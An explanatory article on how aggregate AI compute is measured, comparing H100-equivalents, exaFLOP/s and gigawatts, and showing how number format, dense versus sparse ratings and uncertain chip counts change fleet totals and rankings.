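# Units for measuring aggregate AI compute: H100-equivalents, peak FLOP/s and power capacity

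## What is being counted, and why one number is wanted

Aggregate AI compute is the combined capacity of many AI chips to do the arithmetic that AI models require. The chips come from different makers and years, so comparing two collections of them, or tracking one over time, requires a common unit. The usual choices are the H100-equivalent, which expresses each chip as a number of H100s (a chip Nvidia released in 2022); the exaFLOP/s, a billion billion arithmetic operations per second; and the megawatt or gigawatt of electric power.

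A fleet, meaning all the chips that a total covers, can be described with several of these measures. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data center built around its newest chip, Rubin, list 40,000 of the chips, which together could perform 700 exaFLOP/s when calculating with 8-bit numbers. The choice of measure matters because the figures do not always rise and fall together. Chips differ from each other in several respects, and a total can refer to chips in a warehouse or to chips in use.

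### The chip and its arithmetic

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) defines an AI accelerator, or AI chip, as a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the TPU as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

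These chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. Inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a question.

In both cases most of the arithmetic is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A language model's weights are stored in such grids, and the chip multiplies them by other grids that represent the text. To get each entry of the result, it multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and if the numbers are in floating-point form (the computer's version of scientific notation), the operation is a FLOP. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations, with the 2 counting one multiplication and one addition.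 *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) applies this rule layer by layer to count the operations in a whole language model. Passing a single token (a word or piece of a word) through one grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights takes 128 million operations.

Matrix multiplication's share of the work depends on whether one counts operations or time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) broke down the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Matrix-type operations made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other operations took the remaining 39%, largely because the chip was moving data rather than calculating. *Empowering Vector Architectures for ML* (2025), citing earlier work, puts the matrix share of running time at over 80% for large language models.

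Matrix multiplication also suits the hardware. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations on only n² numbers, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Few other algorithms have this property. By contrast, multiplying two lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and summing the products requires only about half an operation per byte fetched, according to *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model*, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

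### What a datasheet lists

The conversions between units all start from the chip maker's datasheet, whose main figure is peak throughput, the most operations per second the chip can perform. "FLOP/s" means this rate. Datasheets and ministries usually write it as "FLOPS", while engineers write "FLOPs" for a number of operations, which causes a lot of confusion.

Peak throughput depends on the number format, meaning how many bits encode each number. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Peak throughput also depends on whether the maker assumes that the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros. Nvidia's H100 page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk marking that assumption. The ordinary, "dense" rating is half as high.

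Memory capacity determines how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an H100, so its operator has to spread it over several chips. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them also limits how fast the model runs.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and it can limit how fast the chip works. For the 8,000-by-8,000 grid of weights, an H100 running at its 16-bit peak needs about 0.13 microseconds to do the 128 million operations for a single token, but about 38 microseconds to fetch the 128 megabytes of weights. The arithmetic takes as long as the fetching only if the chip processes about 300 tokens together, so that it uses each fetched weight 300 times.

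The datasheet also gives a power rating, roughly the most electricity the chip can draw in sustained use. Nvidia rates the main version of the A100, the H100's predecessor, at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700. A data center draws considerably more than the sum of its chips' ratings.

The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips using Nvidia's specifications. The speeds are dense ratings, in trillions of operations per second. The A100's 8-bit figure is for integer operations, which sources often group with FLOP/s.

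| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, 8-bit | 624 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 19.2 |
| Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 288 |

### Why a count of chips falls short

Chips differ too much in peak throughput for the simplest total, the number of chips, to be useful for most purposes. At 8 bits, one Rubin has the peak throughput of about nine H100s or 28 A100s, as the first row of the table shows. A company that replaced 100,000 A100s with 10,000 Rubins would own a tenth as many chips but have nearly three times the peak throughput.

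The distortion is large in real fleets too. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, which makes its average chip about twice as powerful as the average competing chip. Chips also vary within Amazon's fleet. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips at around a quarter of the computing power of a Trainium2. Counts also understate growth when buyers move to more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled.

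So the chips need weights before anyone adds them up, but the table also shows that the weight depends on which specification is compared. A Rubin is worth 28 A100s by 8-bit throughput, 13 by 16-bit throughput, nine by memory bandwidth, five by link speed and fewer than four by memory capacity. Each ratio is valid, so anyone calculating a single total has to choose one or blend several.

Most researchers measure compute by throughput. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, defends operations per second as the single most useful metric because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip. It then states the result in H100s because a reference chip is more intuitive than a rate with about 20 zeros. This is a reasonable default, though Epoch AI acknowledges that chips also differ in memory and software stability. One company's chips may therefore be more or less effective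 than another's for a given job, even when both amount to the same number of H100-equivalents. The conversion fits training best, since arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there.

### Sold, installed, running, and work done

A weighted total does not show what state the chips are in. Headlines about "compute" may refer to chips sold, chips installed in a data center, chips that are running, or the work chips have done over some period.

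Sales are the easiest to estimate because chip companies report revenue, and many published totals start from sales. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, whether or not anyone has switched them on. It does not subtract retired chips, arguing that the fleet has grown so fast that old ones make little difference. Even a count of chips sold is imprecise. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin by autumn 2026, but Epoch AI found no revenue from it in the company's accounts for the quarter that ended in July, so a revenue-based estimate would have missed the first shipments.

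Chips are installed some time after they are sold. In January 2026, You and colleagues could not confirm that a million Trainium2 chips were operating at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired them, given the time it takes to install chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's sales and deployment. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that pace held steadily, a three-month lag would leave the installed fleet about a fifth smaller than the sold one, and a six-month lag would leave it more than a third smaller. Chips can also sit in warehouses until electricity is available.

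An installed chip may not be running, and there is little public data on how many are in use. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China had 1.88 million petaFLOP/s of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of March 2026, of which a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million, or 73%. The platform can monitor and direct this connected capacity, but the capacity is not necessarily in use.

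Chips can also be counted under the company that owns them or the developer that uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, and notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. A separate Epoch AI database covers the compute that developers use. Amazon's New Carlisle chips serve the AI company Anthropic, so the first database lists them under Amazon and the second under Anthropic, and adding the two together would count them twice. "Use" here means the capacity available to a developer, regardless of how busy the chips are.

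FLOP/s measures the rate of computation, while total FLOP measures the amount done. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. At the H100's dense 8-bit peak, a fleet of that size would perform Grok 4's total in about four days. A real run would take longer because it achieves only part of the peak, and a fleet a tenth the size could reach the same total in ten times the time. One can therefore infer little about a fleet from a model's training total without also knowing how long the run lasted and what share of the peak it achieved.

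The natural measure of inference work is the number of tokens. The Shanghai government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that speakers at a January 2026 summit described a shift from measuring performance in FLOPS to measuring it in token consumption, which is how companies already price access to large models. But tokens are a poor measure of hardware, because the same chip produces far more of them with a small model than with a large one.

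### Who publishes totals

Epoch AI is the main public source of totals in H100-equivalents. Its hardware database holds specifications for over 180 accelerators, mostly from datasheets, and its other databases cover sales, owners, users, imports and data centers. It says it aims to understand what compute means for AI progress and society, not to do financial analysis. The sales figures are estimates for five chip designers, and most have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. Epoch AI also converts the same shipments into power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, before server and building overheads.

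Companies tend to announce computing capacity in gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's finance chief spoke on an earnings call of more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Anthropic's agreement for Google TPUs from 2027 involves roughly 3.5 gigawatts. Power is a practical unit for such deals because the parties can plan for electricity before they know a chip's FLOP/s. Broadcom's arrangement with Google, for example, extends to TPU generations that do not exist yet.

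Governments use compute figures to set targets and write rules. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the industry ministry's new five-year plan calls for 9,800 exaFLOP/s by 2030, compared with 2,185 at the end of June 2026. CGTN gives China's March figure in 16-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit operations, so the two cannot be added without a conversion. The United States, which has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, rates individual chips by a measure called total processing performance. Several governments also impose duties on developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold. These thresholds are set in total FLOP, regardless of the size of the fleet that performed the training.

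## How H100-equivalents are calculated

A total in H100-equivalents is a weighted count of chips. Each chip's weight is its peak throughput divided by the H100's, so for a fleet with several types of chip:

H100-equivalents = (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + …) ÷ 1,979

In this formula, n₁ is the number of chips of one type, p₁ is the peak throughput of one such chip in trillions of operations per second, and 1,979 is the H100's peak. All peak figures are for dense 8-bit operations.

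In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The dataset behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* counts 51,254 TPU v7s as 119,499 H100-equivalents, or 2.33 each. That ratio corresponds to a peak of about 4,614 trillion operations per second for the TPU v7, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100.

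In the same dataset, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 127,000 H100s and H200s (weight 1), 17,000 H20s (weight 0.15), and 347,000 B200s and 541,000 B300s (weight 2.53) in the third quarter of 2025. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives 2.37 million H100-equivalents from 1.03 million chips. The B200 and B300, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up 86% of the chips and 95% of the computing power.

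The weights below come from Epoch AI's estimates. Those for Huawei's Ascend chips are approximate.

| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 0.26 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
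| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 |

### Reading the datasheet

An easy mistake is to divide one chip's "sparse" rating, which assumes the chip skips zeros, by another chip's dense rating. This makes the weight twice as large as it should be.

The H100 also comes in several versions. The 1,979 figure is for the SXM version, the usual one in large servers. The PCIe card draws less power, and Nvidia's datasheet figures for it work out to 1,513, so counting PCIe cards as full H100s overstates their throughput by 31%.

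"8-bit" is also ambiguous because it covers both floating-point numbers (FP8) and integers (INT8). The H100 runs both at the same speed, but the B300 is much slower with integers. Nvidia rates a server with eight B300s at 72 petaFLOP/s in FP8 but only 3 peta-operations (3 million billion operations) per second in INT8. By its integer rating, a B300 would count as less than a tenth of an H100. Epoch AI's chip-sales methodology avoids this by using each chip's highest rating among formats of 8 bits or more. The A100's weight therefore comes from its integer rating and the B300's from its floating-point rating, which is sensible if developers use whichever format is fast on their chip.

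### Three example fleets

Three imaginary fleets make it easier to compare units.

Fleet A has 100,000 B300s in Nvidia's eight-chip HGX servers. Each server's 72 petaFLOP/s rating is sparse, so its dense rating is 36 petaFLOP/s, or 4,500 trillion operations per second per chip. That makes each B300 equivalent to 2.27 H100s.

Fleet B has 240,000 H100s of the SXM version.

Fleet C has 300,000 H20s. The H20 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia designed to sell in China within US export limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second without naming the number format. Epoch AI's data imply the same figure at 8 bits, so each H20 is worth 0.15 H100s.

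| Fleet | Chips | Peak per chip, dense 8-bit (trillions per second) | Total (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 B300s | 4,500 | 450 | 227,000 |
| B | 240,000 H100s | 1,979 | 475 | 240,000 |
| C | 300,000 H20s | 296 | 89 | 45,000 |

C has the most chips but less than a fifth of B's peak throughput. B leads A by about 6%.

B's lead depends on how the B300s are packaged. Nvidia also sells the B300 in a 72-chip rack called the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia's rating for the whole rack, halved and divided by 72, gives 5,000 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rating, 100,000 B300s are 253,000 H100-equivalents, and A overtakes B. Epoch AI applies the higher rating to all B300s because racks are by far the most common form in which Blackwell chips ship. This is a reasonable shortcut for a world total, where the difference of about 11% affects only the minority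 of chips in other servers, but it could put two similar fleets in the wrong order. The comparison here uses the lower HGX rating for fleet A.

### What a new reference chip can and cannot change

Choosing a different reference chip never changes which fleet is larger. A fleet's total is the sum of n × p over its chip types, divided by the reference chip's peak. Switching from the H100 to a chip with peak s therefore multiplies every total by the same constant, 1,979 ÷ s, and leaves the ratio between any two fleets unchanged.

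The table converts the three fleets into equivalents of each of four reference chips: the A100 (624), the H100 (1,979), the HGX version of the B300 (4,500) and the Rubin (17,500).

| Fleet | A100-equivalents | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents | Rubin-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 721,000 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 25,700 |
| B | 761,000 | 240,000 | 105,500 | 27,100 |
| C | 142,000 | 45,000 | 19,700 | 5,100 |

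The numbers shrink by a factor of 28 from left to right, but B's total is 6% higher than A's in every column. Market shares and growth rates don't change either, because they are also ratios between totals.

Measuring a different attribute of the chips can change which fleet ranks higher, because the weights change by a different factor for each type of chip. Suppose that fleet A has only B300s and fleet B has only H100s, with 2.4 times as many chips in B. Fleet A then leads only on attributes for which one B300 is worth more than 2.4 H100s. On 8-bit throughput a B300 is worth 2.27 H100s, so B leads. On memory capacity it is worth about 3.3, since eight B300s have 2.1 terabytes in total and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so A leads.

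More generally, suppose fleet Y has k times as many chips as fleet X. X has more of an attribute in total if each of its chips has more than k times as much of it as each of Y's. The fleets' ranking therefore reverses between two attributes exactly when k lies between the two per-chip ratios of X to Y. For mixed fleets, the same rule applies to the average chip in each fleet.

The same rule produces a larger reversal between fleets B and C. C has 1.25 times as many chips as B, so it leads on any measure that counts an H20 as more than 0.8 H100s. At 8-bit precision an H20 counts as only 0.15, so B leads. But Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed and not its memory bandwidth, which TweakTown gives as 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Measured by bandwidth, an H20 counts as 1.19 H100s, and C ranks first of the three fleets, with 1.2 million terabytes per second compared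 with 804,000 for B.

Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit rating as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Replacing every H100 with an H200 would not change a company's total.

The choice of attribute also affects real totals. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold over one year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a gap that changing the reference chip could not have produced.

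The choice of reference chip therefore mostly affects how readable the totals are, while the choice to measure throughput, and to measure it at 8-bit precision, can change how much each chip counts relative to the others.

### Why the H100, and why 8 bits

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit ratings because it believes 8-bit formats are now widespread in both inference and training at the major AI companies. According to Epoch, the number of bits usually makes little difference to the ratios between chips, since most chips double in speed when the number of bits is halved. Exceptions include the B300 at 4 bits.

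*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress, also uses 8-bit ratings for most of its comparisons. The newer Blackwell chips support 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips, the H100's generation, do not. The report argues that frontier developers still used 8 bits more often, even on Blackwell, and that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. A Hopper chip can also store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives it part of the benefit. On this view, a comparison at 4 bits would overstate the newer chips' advantage. The argument depends on what developers were doing in late 2025, so it could stop holding as their methods change.

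Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". The formula does not account for how much of its peak performance a chip achieves in practice.

### Other reference chips

People often compared chips to the A100 before the H100 became the standard, and some still do when describing Chinese chips. Several press reports give the performance of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 as about 80% of an A100's, but not the measure used. Epoch AI found an integer rating of 512 trillion operations per second for the chip, which is 82% of the A100's 624, so the press figure may well refer to 8-bit throughput. Since an A100 is about 0.32 H100-equivalents on that measure, the Siyuan 590 is about 0.82 × 0.32 = 0.26.

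IFP projects how much computing power the United States and China will acquire, using a B300 running at 8 bits as its unit. In scenarios where AI companies can make good use of 4-bit arithmetic, IFP counts each B300 as three units because the chip is three times as fast at 4 bits, while Hopper chips keep their 8-bit value. The unit has the same name in every scenario, but the measured attribute changes, which can change the relative size of fleets. A reader who sees only "B300-equivalents" in a headline can't tell which version was used.

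The case for replacing the H100 as the unit gets stronger each year because the chip is becoming less familiar. Epoch AI estimates that combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later. One Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s, so new data centers will soon have totals many times larger than their number of chips. The H100 also has no 4-bit arithmetic, so if the industry moves to 4 bits, anyone calculating 4-bit H100-equivalents will have to divide by the H100's 8-bit rating instead.

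However, a long series is easier to read in a constant unit, and the obvious successors to the H100 also have problems. The B300 has two 8-bit ratings, depending on the server, and Nvidia still labels its Rubin specifications as preliminary. It seems better to keep the H100 and print the total in exaFLOP/s next to it, so that readers can convert to another chip and see which H100 rating the author used.

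### How uncertain counts affect the total

The numbers of chips are known less precisely than the weights, which are mostly known to three digits. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's quarterly revenue, splits it among chip types using remarks from earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price per chip. The result is sensitive to the price. Epoch AI's split gives about $126 billion of revenue from Hopper chips outside China through October 2025, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

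Google's TPUs are harder to count because the company does not disclose what it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and adds a profit margin for Broadcom, which gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPU v7. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

An error in the number of chips changes the total by the size of the error times the chip's weight. If Epoch AI counts 100,000 too many B300s, its total is 253,000 H100-equivalents too high, compared with 15,000 for the same error with H20s.

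Epoch AI's model can be checked against sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which amount to 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so multiplying his figure by 2.53, the number of H100-equivalents per Blackwell, would count every Blackwell twice. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two counts differ by 2% in total chips but by about 8% in H100-equivalents (11.6 million from Huang's figures against 10.7 million from the model), because the model has too few Blackwells, which are the more powerful chips.

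The width of Epoch AI's 90% intervals varies a lot by chip. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips for the B300 and 24,000 to 78,000 for the TPU v7, which had just entered production. Converting to H100-equivalents usually leaves the relative width unchanged, because Epoch AI multiplies both ends by the same weight. Huawei's chips are an exception because their specifications are also uncertain. Published 16-bit ratings for versions of the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so its interval is proportionally wider in H100-equivalents than in chips.

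Such intervals cover only the errors that the modeler thought of, and the estimates for some chips have no interval. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and noted that it was relatively confident the number exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that the number was just over 1.4 million. The correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

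That was about 5% of the world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had just published. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that total to January 8, 2026. At the H100's dense 8-bit peak, 15 million H100-equivalents is about 30,000 exaFLOP/s. Epoch AI later put cumulative sales through 2025 at around 20 million, more than half of them in 2025.

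Epoch AI's estimates suggest that counting retired chips inflates these totals only slightly. The Nvidia and Google chips it records through the end of 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if all of them had been retired, a total of 15 million would be about a tenth too high. The error would grow if sales slowed and old chips became a larger share of the stock.

The totals also omit some chips, such as Meta's and Microsoft's in-house designs and those of startups like Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, instead counts only chips above a minimum performance set just below that of the A100. Google's TPU v5e falls below this minimum. Removing it from Epoch AI's data takes out about 2.4 million chips but only 470,000 H100-equivalents, so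 the minimum affects a count of chips much more than it affects a weighted total. The H20 also falls below the minimum, so fleet C would not be counted at all.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI figure of about 12 million H100-equivalents for July 2026. This is lower than the global figure from January because it covers only about 60 very large data centers, including sites still under construction.

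When intervals are as wide as Epoch AI's, a small difference between two estimates is weak evidence of which fleet is larger. Suppose outside analysts had estimated the sizes of fleets A and B, each with a 90% interval spanning a factor of two, and the errors were independent and symmetric in percentage terms. B's 6% lead would then give it only about a 57% chance of being the larger fleet. With its fivefold lead over C, B would almost certainly still be larger than C.

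## How the choice of number format changes the total

The number format makes little difference to many chips' weights, but it greatly changes the weights of some widely used ones. Nvidia's B300, for example, has three times the weight when measured at 4 bits rather than 8.

### Why shorter numbers run faster

Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak throughput, because wires that carry one 16-bit number per cycle can carry two 8-bit numbers instead. XPU.pub, a chip analysis site, infers that Google did this in the TPU v7, fitting two 8-bit multiply-and-add operations onto each 16-bit data path. Halving the bits also shrinks the multiplier circuit to roughly a quarter of its size, because it combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, much like long multiplication on paper. The adders and wiring around it shrink less.

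Using fewer bits reduces precision. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Integer formats such as INT8 space the values evenly. Floating-point formats such as FP8 space them closely near zero and more widely farther away, which helps when a calculation mixes very small and very large numbers.

Even a floating-point format needs a scale factor when it has only 16 values. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit factor that multiplies all of them. This adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number, which is why Nvidia puts the memory saving over FP8 at about 1.8 times instead of two.

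If every chip followed the halving rule, the choice of format would not affect H100-equivalents. Each chip's peak at b bits would be K ÷ b, where K is a constant for that chip, so dividing by the H100's peak at the same b would cancel the b and leave the ratio of the two constants. A total in exaFLOP/s would still depend on the format. Fleet B's 240,000 H100s can perform 237 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 475 at 8 bits, so an exaFLOP/s figure with no stated format could easily be off by a factor of two.

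### Eight chips at three precisions

If a chip lacks a format, the table below uses its fastest rating among longer formats. The H100 has no 4-bit format, for example, so it keeps its 8-bit rating in the 4-bit comparison. Counting it as zero would leave a usable chip out of the total, and doubling its 8-bit speed would assume circuits it does not have. The table treats integer and floating-point ratings equally, as Epoch AI's 8-bit weights do.

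The ratings are dense, in trillions of operations per second. "None" means that the chip has no rating at that length.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 1,248 (INT4) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 4.55 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 6.82 |
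| TPU v5p | 459 | 918 (INT8) | none | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,520 (INT8) | none | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The B200 and B300 figures are Nvidia's ratings for eight-chip HGX servers, divided by eight. Most of the others come from the makers' documents, including Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and Amazon Web Services' *Trainium2 Architecture*. The TPU v5p's 8-bit figure comes from a trade-press article, The Next Platform's *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, which gives 8.22 exa-operations per second for a pod of 8,960 chips, or about 918 trillion per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800 trillion at 16 bits for the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI's weight of 0.77 implies about 1,520 trillion at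 8 bits.

No weight in the table changes by more than about 5% between 16 and 8 bits. The B200 follows the halving rule exactly, but its weight doubles at 4 bits because the H100 runs no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. The A100's weight also doubles, because it supports INT4, an integer format that Nvidia dropped from the H100. INT4 has only 16 evenly spaced values, so a reader who doubts that developers would run a current model on it can keep the A100 at 0.32.

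### Chips that break the halving rule

The B300 gains more from 4-bit numbers than the rule predicts. Nvidia sells 72-chip racks of B200s and B300s as the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. At 8 bits, both racks have a dense peak of 360 petaFLOP/s, or 182 H100-equivalents. At 4 bits, Nvidia rates the GB200 rack at 720 petaFLOP/s (364 H100-equivalents) and the GB300 rack at 1,080 petaFLOP/s (546 H100-equivalents). A company that bought GB300 racks instead of the same number of GB200 racks would therefore add the same amount to its 8-bit total but 50% more to its 4-bit total.

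Some newer chips also break the rule between 16 and 8 bits. Nvidia's preliminary ratings for Rubin are 4,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 and 35,000 at 4, so one Rubin is worth 4.0, 8.8 or 17.7 H100s. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 671 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, but 2,517 at both 8 and 4 bits. The chip's matrix unit can take in four times as many numbers per cycle in one 8-bit format, MXFP8, as in AWS's other dense formats. Using 4-bit numbers instead saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. A Trainium3 is therefore worth 0.68 H100s at 16 bits and 1.27 at 8 or 4. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit totals will grow as such chips spread.

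The choice of number format can even reverse the ranking of two Huawei chips. The 910C supports INT8 arithmetic but not FP8. Huawei says its successor, the Ascend 950, will deliver 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in a 4-bit format. The 950 would count as 0.51 H100s at 8 bits, below the 910C's 0.77, and as 1.01 at 4 bits, above the 910C's 0.77. Epoch AI notes that Huawei gave the 950 a smaller area of logic circuits than the 910C, so a lower 8-bit speed is not surprising.

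Rubin's FP8 rating is 70 times its INT8 rating of 250, an even wider gap than the B300's. Google's older chips are instead faster in INT8. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists 459 for both BF16 and FP8, half the chip's reported INT8 speed. XPU.pub calls the TPU v7 the first TPU to support FP8, so earlier ones probably convert FP8 numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them. Google Cloud lists the TPU v6e, the next model after the v5p, at 918 in FP8, while StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* gives 1,836 for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's weight of 0.93 corresponds to the higher figure. Using Google's FP8 figures would give the v6e a weight of 0.46 and halve the computing power of every v6e and v5p in the total.

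Treating INT8 as equal to FP8 seems fair for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that INT8 on the Ascend 910 is about as computationally efficient as FP8 on chips that support it natively. Treating the two as equal is less safe for training, where the numbers span a wider range. If a developer trains in FP8 on H100s but has to use 16-bit numbers on chips without FP8, the peaks to compare are 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, 312 for the A100 and 800 for the 910C. An A100 is then worth 0.16 H100s and a 910C 0.40, about half their values in the 8-bit column.

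### Dense and sparse ratings

Sparse ratings apply only when the developer has set some of a model's weights to zero. In the scheme Nvidia introduced with the A100, zeroing two of every four neighboring weights doubles throughput. Removing half of the weights can make the model worse, but a developer who keeps them gets only the dense speed.

Nvidia's product page lists a sparse BF16 rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is easy to mistake for the dense BF16 rating. The chip's dense 8-bit rating is the same number. Dividing the A100's dense BF16 rating of 312 TFLOP/s by the H100's sparse rating gives the A100 a weight of 0.16 H100-equivalents instead of 0.32.

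Published comparisons sometimes mix dense and sparse ratings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists FP8 throughput as 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B200 and 10 for the B300, which makes the newer chip look more than twice as fast. But 4.5 matches the B200's dense rating in an HGX server, and 10 matches the B300's sparse rating in a rack. Nvidia's comparison lists both chips at 5 dense and 10 sparse. In the example fleets, counting fleet B's H100s at their sparse 3,958 teraFLOP/s and fleet A's B300s at their dense 4,500 would turn B's 6% lead into a lead of more than two to one.

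Halving a sparse rating doesn't always give the dense one. Nvidia advertises its DGX B300 server at 144 petaFLOP/s for inference, which is a sparse 4-bit figure. The dense figure is 108. An eight-chip B200 server has the same sparse rating, but the B300 server's dense rating is 50% higher than its 72. Nvidia's headline figure of 50 petaFLOP/s for a Rubin chip is also sparse, and the dense equivalent is 35.

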